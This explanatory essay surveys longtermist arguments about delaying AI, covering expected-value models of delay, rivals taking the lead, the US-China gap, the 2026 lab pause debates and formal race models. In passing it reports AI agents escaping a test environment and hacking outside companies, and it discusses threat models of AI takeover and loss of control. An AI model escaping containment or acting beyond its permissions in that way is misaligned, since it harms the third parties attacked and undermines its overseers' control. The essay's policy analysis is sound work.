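# Longtermist arguments against delaying AI

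## What longtermism says about delaying AI

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority today, because most of the people who could ever live would live then. Longtermists usually favour caution with artificial intelligence (AI), since a catastrophe could wipe out everything that might have followed, while a late start would lose only time. Some writers who share this concern for the distant future argue against delay, on the grounds that it could hand the lead in AI to worse actors, waste a favourable political moment, prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers, or put part of the universe's resources out of reach.

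The dispute matters in practice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September.

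An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, and existential risk is the chance of one. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, but a war that killed billions would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Much of the worry about AI is that an unaligned superintelligence might pursue other goals and that people might be unable to stop it.

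### The usual case for delay

The usual longtermist case for delaying AI is that delay lowers existential risk, and that lowering existential risk matters far more than reaching a good future sooner.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future people at a quadrillion (10^15) or more. They give civilisation a 1 percent chance of lasting the roughly billion years that Earth stays habitable, with about 10 billion people per century, as now. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth roughly a billion lives. The calculation holds only if a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If welfare stays constant and is discounted by 1 percent a year, everything after the first century makes up only about 37 percent of the total, however long the future lasts.

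In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws history as a curve whose height is the value of humanity's condition at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement moves the curve earlier by a fixed time, such as one year, and a delay moves it later. If something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, sets the end date, an advancement of length δt adds about (v_end − v_now) × δt, where v_now is the value per year today and v_end is the value per year at the end. This is because humanity skips a period of length δt at today's level and gains one at the final level. A delay of the same length loses that amount.

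This expression does not depend on the length of the future, whereas the benefit of preventing extinction grows with each year humanity would go on to survive. If humanity soon reaches a high plateau and stays there for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, a year's delay loses at most about a millionth of the total value. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching the plateau by more than one part in a million. If the end date instead depends on progress, because some late technology will destroy civilisation whenever it arrives, then in Ord's simplest model delay loses nothing and gives humanity an extra year at today's level.

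The loss from delay can still be enormous in absolute terms. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10^17 people lived at the end of civilisation, with lives ten times as good as today's, one more year of that civilisation would contain over a hundred thousand times as much value as the whole lives of everyone now alive. But a catastrophe would forfeit every such year, not just one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued along these lines in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

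The claim that delay lowers the risk from AI is empirical and much less secure. There are good reasons to want more time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But these reasons don't show that the extra time would make AI safer.

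*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives an example of how regulation could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation lowers that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain, and its figures are based on judgement.

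The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much safety research such a result would require. In the paper's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the monthly danger from the final model would be about 57 times the permitted ceiling, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, made up of the 18 that full-speed development would take and the 12 it can spare before a rival catches up. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the danger under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

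Most longtermist arguments for speed are compatible with giving priority to safety. They rest on the claim that delay does not increase safety, or on other losses that mount while humanity waits.

### Four kinds of delay

People who argue about delay often have different policies in mind. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate among longtermists, forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was. David Manheim, who took part, thought afterwards that many opponents had objected to a different policy from the one supporters wanted.

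A unilateral slowdown is one company or country slowing its AI work while others do not. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training its own models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Countries can also act alone. One option from the AI Futures Project would require all US labs, but no Chinese labs, to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.

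A coordinated pause is a verified halt or slowdown agreed among all the leading developers. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the plans AI executives floated in September 2026 depend on collaboration between rivals and, to an extent, on government regulation. Such a pause could be long. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

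In a short, timed pause, developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced systems to experiment on, and resume before anyone overtakes them. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause can last a little under two years. *Pause For Thought* calls this a surgical pause and warns that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. A single lab could try it, or several could agree on it.

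Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to impose an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. A permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe if most of the future's potential value depends on advanced AI. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might become such a ban without anyone intending it, and cited supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent.

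An objection to one of these policies may not apply to the others. Fear that China will take the lead is a reason to oppose American restraint, but a much weaker reason to oppose a verified agreement that includes China. Similarly, fear of permanent stagnation counts against a ban but hardly against six more months of testing.

### A formula for comparing the arguments

Delay affects the long-run future through four channels, and a simple product keeps them apart. It is bookkeeping, not a theory that any of these writers has put forward. After a delay of length D, the expected value of the future is

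S(D) × q(D) × v(D) × r(D)

- S is the chance that civilisation survives the wait.
- q is the chance that the AI transition then goes well.
- v is the value of the future after a successful transition, given whose values prevail.
- r is the share of cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, that humanity's descendants can still reach.

When the factors of a product change by small percentages, the product changes by roughly the sum of those percentages. So another year of delay is worthwhile when the combined proportional gains in q and v exceed the combined proportional losses in S and r.

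To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the AI transition has a 20 percent chance of failure and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Other dangers have a hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far) of 0.2 percent a year, while v and r stay constant. The first year of delay raises q from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, and lowers S by 0.2 percent. Each later year raises q by less. After about 22 years, the AI risk is roughly 2 percent and another year would add only 0.2 percent to q, so the delay should end. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, it should end after about eight years, at an AI risk near 9 percent. If a year's delay let a reckless rival take over, so that q fell from 80 to 78 percent, that year of delay would not be worthwhile.

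Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) contains a version of this rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that includes only background danger and AI risk. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take an AI risk of a few percent.

The values of the four factors depend on the kind of delay, so a coordinated pause of a year may raise q even if a unilateral slowdown of the same length would lower it. The main arguments for speed fit into the formula as follows.

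| Argument for speed | Factor | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | q and v | The lead passes from a developer that slows down to one with less care or worse aims |
| Racing | q | A smaller lead gives developers more reason to cut corners on safety |
| Overhang | q | Unused computing power or knowledge builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards |
| Lock-in | v | Whoever gets there first may fix the future's values, so better actors should hurry |
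| Value drift | v | The values that guide society may be worse after a long wait |
| State risk | S | Dangers such as nuclear war accumulate with time |
| Growth | S | Faster progress shortens the period in which civilisation is most vulnerable |
| Cosmic resources | r | Stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach |
| Effective accelerationism | the yardstick for v | Physics itself favours faster growth |
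| AI successors | the zero for failure | A future under AI control could be as valuable as a human one |

The views in the last two rows differ from the formula in how they assign value, not just in one of its numbers. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology developed as fast as possible, bases its standard of what is worth promoting on thermodynamics. The row on AI successors conflicts with the formula's assumption that a failed transition has no value. Anyone who expects AI systems that displaced humanity to lead worthwhile lives will reject that assumption and see much less to gain from raising q.

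The formula also assumes that v is positive. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether average well-being in the future will be above zero. If it were below zero, a better chance of survival would make the expected total worse, and the rule would give the wrong answer about when to delay. The sign matters for Ord's curve too: if the future ends at a fixed stage of progress, hastening it loses value when the present is good and gains value when the present is bad. Where good and terrible futures are both real possibilities, v may average out near zero, and a "proportional gain" in it means little. The remedy is to replace the product with the sum of each outcome's probability times its value.

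### People now alive

A different argument for speed appeals to the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might bring cures for ageing and disease in time for many of those now living. Bostrom calculates that if success raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would be better for them than never launching, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent.

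That calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If future generations count, the deaths during a year's delay, though terrible, barely change the value of the long-run future, while extinction removes nearly all of it. A risk that looks acceptable when only living people count can therefore look reckless to a longtermist. In reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to defend counting only the living as the correct stance and described it as one possible component of a more complex one.

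## If a careful developer slows down, who takes the lead

Displacement occurs when a company or country slows down and loses the lead in AI to one that does not. Fear of displacement is an old objection to caution. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists the reasons people gave at the time for not wanting to slow AI even though they thought it might kill everyone. The first, which Grace credits to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a campaign for slower progress would mostly restrain the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies. More reckless developers would then develop advanced AI first, and the future would depend on their competence and values.

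Other reasons on Grace's list were that nobody can coordinate the whole world, that campaigning would damage relations with AI developers whose goodwill helps safety, that regulators do not understand the technology, that delay only postpones the end by a few years, that fast progress might be safer, and that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks. Grace thought many of these were at least somewhat wrong, and suspected they came from a bad habit of treating any force above zero as overwhelming, such as dismissing a regulation as worthless because it fails to stop every dangerous project.

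The displacement argument invites the same mistake, because its force depends on quantities. It has four premises:

1. The developer that would slow down is more careful than its rivals.
2. The rivals would not slow down too.
3. They would catch up before the slowdown had bought enough safety.
4. A world in which they lead is worse.

If all four premises hold, slowing down does more harm than good. People apply the argument both to competition among companies within the United States and to competition between the United States and China, and a premise can be much stronger in one case than in the other.

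### How much risk of losing the lead is acceptable

RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If things go right about 80 percent of the time when the careful company moves quickly, but only 60 percent of the time when anyone else does, then stopping unilaterally is a bad bet because it lets someone else take the lead.

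Suppose a partial slowdown raises the careful company's chance of success from 80 to 90 percent but brings a probability x of losing the lead to rivals with a 60 percent chance. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × x, which exceeds 80 percent if x is below one third. If the rivals are nearly as careful, with a 75 percent chance of success, the slowdown improves the odds as long as x is below two thirds. But if the rivals' chance is 60 percent and the extra time lifts the careful company's only to 82 percent, x has to stay below about 9 percent.

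Nobody has measured these numbers, but they illustrate why two people who both fear that rivals would take the lead can disagree about a slowdown. One may think the rivals are much worse, or the extra time much less useful, than the other does.

### A lead as a stock of months

In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if America is two years ahead, it can perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. If the two sides are level, he said, each has to worry both that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate.

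On this view, a developer that slows down uses up some of its lead. If the leader would build dangerously capable AI in month 12 and its nearest rival would do so in month 21, the lead is nine months. If the leader then halts capabilities work for six months to do safety research, it will build that AI in month 18 instead.

A rival that does all its own research still arrives in month 21. The leader has gained six months for safety and keeps a three-month lead.

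A rival that learns from the leader's published work will not keep to that schedule. Such a rival might, for example, reproduce each advance nine months after publication and discover nothing by itself. When the leader halts, this rival still has nine months of published work to copy, so the gap at first shrinks to three months. The rival then runs out of work to copy and stalls for six months, and the gap grows back to nine. It reaches dangerous AI in month 27. The halt delays both developers, but the leader has its full lead back by the time dangerous AI arrives.

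| Case | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| Six-month halt, independent rival | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Six-month halt, rival half dependent on the leader | Month 18 | About month 24 | About 6 months |
| Six-month halt, rival wholly dependent on the leader | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |

None of the four rows applies if a rival steals the finished model, because the rival then arrives at almost the same time as the leader, whether or not the leader slowed down. A leader can also protect its stock by publishing less, which Grace listed as one way a laboratory can slow others.

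### The gap between the United States and China

The nine months in the example are close to current estimates. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. So a leading American company that halts for six months would probably lose first place to another American company well before any Chinese company caught up.

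The American lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about nine to one. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because it competes with Chinese developers and gains from chip controls, but Chinese executives have said much the same. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that the company's problem had been bans on chip shipments, never money. Liang also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results.

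Parrack estimates how much the advantage in chips speeds up research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among parallel workers, this might make the American laboratory only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. It could match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without falling behind, and adds that taking more care may not reduce speed much anyway, because safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release.

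The conclusion may not hold if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or if export controls fail. Parrack says the lead in models is largely an illusion if China can take it overnight by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). American laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Parrack counts this as a reason to slow down, since better security takes time. It is also a reason to doubt that speed protects the lead, because a faster laboratory with poor security produces better models for others to steal.

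In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", meaning that it aims to follow America closely rather than overtake it. By his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Meanwhile it uses smuggled chips and stolen techniques to stay within a year or two of American models, and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, China looks more like the dependent rival in the example than the independent one, and an American slowdown would slow China too. But China may be following by choice, and if it ran out of work to copy, its capable researchers could start doing more of their own.

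### What safety rules would cost the lead

Alexander also estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead, starting from a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth one or two years. The rules then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly required the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that such testing might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories suggested that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander allowed another 1 percent for future demands such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce the computing advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

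If equal ratios of computing power correspond to equal amounts of time, that reduction amounts to a loss of roughly three to six days. Alexander compared it with selling advanced chips to China, which would cut the advantage from tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would be a loss of about 8 to 17 months.

The estimate is a reply to people who oppose modest regulation because of competition with China. Alexander thought such rules might even help the American lead, since SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their model weights. But the estimate is of little use for judging a six-month halt, which would use up a quarter to a half of a one- or two-year lead. It also doesn't cover the slower pace that AI executives asked for ten months later.

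### How faster research changes the value of a month

A month's lead is worth less when everyone is moving faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

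Faster research can make a slowdown less damaging to the leader's position. Suppose the leader is nine months of ordinary progress ahead and now works at double speed, while the rival still works at the ordinary pace. A six-month halt lets the rival close six of those months. When the leader resumes, it gains a month of progress on the rival every month and has its full lead back half a year later.

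If the rival doubles its speed as well, it covers the nine months of progress in four and a half months and overtakes the leader during the six-month halt. Safety researchers also have less calendar time before the danger arrives, so they get less done unless AI speeds up their work by as much.

Which case applies depends on whether rivals share in the acceleration, and METR's inquiry covered only Anthropic. Chinese developers have fewer chips on which to run AI researchers, which favours the first case. The second is more likely between American companies with similar models and numbers of chips. The displacement argument is stronger for those companies, and so is the argument that they should slow down together.

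### The debate in 2026

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). By June it was calling for joint action. The company said a real pause would need several major developers, most notably in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (*Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, CNA, 2026).

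On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace, though not for a halt. Amodei gave two reasons: AI's growing part in its own development, and the summer's hacks by OpenAI's agents. One or two more years, used for alignment research, could in Amodei's view greatly reduce the risk. (Whether a pause does more good now than it would have done earlier is a separate question.) The essay proposes three steps:

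- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that endorsements from the other big laboratories came within a day, from Altman at OpenAI, Elon Musk at xAI and Google's leadership. The premise that rivals would not slow down looks weaker after that, at least within the United States. But a company can agree in public without slowing down. The article describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI willing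 to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Investors added to the pressure, and AI stocks fell that week.

The proposal had a mixed reception in Washington. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the displacement argument against it and praised President Trump's posts about who would win. But by late November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord that favours steps like the embedded evaluators.

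China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. Chip controls lengthen a lead, but they may also make the other side less willing to slow down, which is a problem for anyone who measures a lead only in months. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nevertheless saw signs of an opening and urged both governments to discuss the pace of AI at their September dialogue.

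On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also disclosed a delay at Anthropic, which some coverage exaggerated. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a paused release. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced by StanislavKrym, the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Ortutay adds that Amodei would extend the delay if safety progress fell short by January.

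Anthropic's six-week delay would take far less than six weeks off a nine-month lead, because its other research goes on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is probably slightly too low. A rule that kept each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. The small effect should reassure anyone worried about displacement, since a company can gain six weeks for security and lose only a few days of its lead. It also makes the delay weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss of position. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of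 training anyway.

In early December Amodei said explicitly that the United States should not pause unless China does too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The article quotes him as putting the chance of that at "very low" and adding "but we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable. Amodei doubted that such an agreement could last and preferred national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

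Lifland would take the steps in a different order. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so no unilateral slowdown can be enough. The United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing. Both writers want to keep the United States ahead if no agreement is possible, but they disagree about whether an American pause might change China's refusal.

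Grace responds to pessimism about coordination by pointing out that countries have held back valuable technologies without a world government or even a treaty, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and geoengineering. People stopped because they thought the work was wrong or dangerous, or feared what others would think. The comparison is limited because few governments believed that cloning would decide who dominated the world, but it counts against assuming that every rival will race whatever the others do.

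### "Better us than them"

Any developer can claim to be the careful one. If five companies each believe they are safer than the other four, all five can use the displacement argument to justify continuing, although at most one of them can be right. The same holds for countries. Outsiders cannot rely on a company that makes this argument to tell them whether it is actually more careful than its rivals.

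Critics can cite several events from 2026. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company calling for a slower pace was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments dropped in February. The Next Web's list of signatories ranges from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. This evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, but it does suggest that the gap in care may be smaller than the one between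 80 and 60 percent in the earlier example. A smaller gap makes a slowdown easier to justify.

The premise that a rival's lead would be worse also needs an argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. It is unclear which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. The more likely it is that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, the less it matters who builds it. If control did hold, whether a future under Chinese leadership would be worse would depend on values and institutions.

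Amodei answers the charge of racing by saying that Anthropic aims for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company sets an example and its competitors copy its safety practices. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence makes others pursue it too, which is a poor trade if the safety practices they copy are inadequate. If he is right, the careful developer causes part of its rivals' speed, and the displacement argument is wrong to treat that speed as fixed.

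Even if the displacement argument is sound, it justifies only staying just far enough ahead, not going as fast as possible. A developer that races only because it fears being displaced should also welcome a joint slowdown and help build ways to verify it. Amodei also grants that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a careful developer that slipped to second place would keep some influence over how safely the others build AI.

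## How racing changes the risk

The calculations in the previous section gave each developer a fixed chance of getting AI right. But developers partly choose how careful to be, and one with a rival close behind may be less careful. If they all respond to each other by speeding up, every developer's chance of getting AI right can fall.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's safety level affects the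 risk.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to the largest possible difference in skill between teams. If µ is 10, the advantage is only a tenth of that difference.

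The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e). But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then lowering its safety only adds a risk ε of disaster. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en). Once µ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

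If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by ∆ and has safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − ∆, so winning is worth about s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1) and 0.6 at half enmity (e = 0.5).

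In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones take more care. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

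Nobody knows µ or the level of enmity for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. If µ is 4, the risk with two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities falls from 67 to 23 percent. With µ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five even lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

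The finding that ignorance is safest depends on the teams choosing only once, without being able to respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. Secrecy might make a one-off race safer but still cause an agreement to fail, because a firm can't respond to cheating it doesn't see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two firms over time, each able to pause or race at any moment. It describes behaviour in which tied firms both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than is safe, but race once it is far more capable than that. If real firms behave like this, restraint is easier to establish early.

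The Armstrong model has mixed implications for the argument about displacement. It supports the idea that a lead lets a careful developer take more safety precautions. But if the leader speeds up and its rival does the same, the gap between them (∆) stays the same and neither gains any room for caution.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence are true, the race is extremely dangerous even for a country that expects to win. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed about this prospect, and concerned above all with their own survival.

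Racing could lead to war because the winner might gain so much power. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. An American project could avoid attack if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, but then it would have no one to race against. It could try to stay secret, but its energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or its rivals could hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the project would have no lead that let it slow down for safety.

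Racing also raises the risk of losing control of AI. A system that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous to lose control of. Such a system would give its developer a decisive advantage only if AI improved very quickly, because rivals could match, copy or sabotage slower progress. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race takes researchers away from that work.

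A controlled superintelligence could still destroy democracy in the country that built it. The few officials or executives in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system worked or whom it obeyed.

The claim about severity follows from the assumptions, since anything that can overpower all the world's armies can overpower its owner. The claim about likelihood is weaker. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and someone who favours racing can agree that fast progress raises the probability while still putting it at 2 percent.

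It is also uncertain whether a decisive prize would lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing too, but they give reasons to doubt that a rival would strike first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. Rendall and his co-authors add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

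The danger to democracy gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter a government that expects to hold the power itself. A longtermist also has to compare the concentration of power in Washington with the concentration that would follow if another country won.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar assumption in its model but describes it as probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Dropping this assumption could make racing more tempting when the AI risk is low, because a state that raced and lost would not lose everything.

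Racing could also turn out badly if the first assumption is false. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that much stronger countries often fail to impose their will on weaker ones, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If AI made America stronger but not dominant, the two sides could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more destructive weapons and less trust.

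These points make a good case that both countries would be better off if neither raced. They don't show that a country should hold back when its rival is already racing, because that depends on which game the two are playing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, each side does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who will each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. Katzke and Futerman call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

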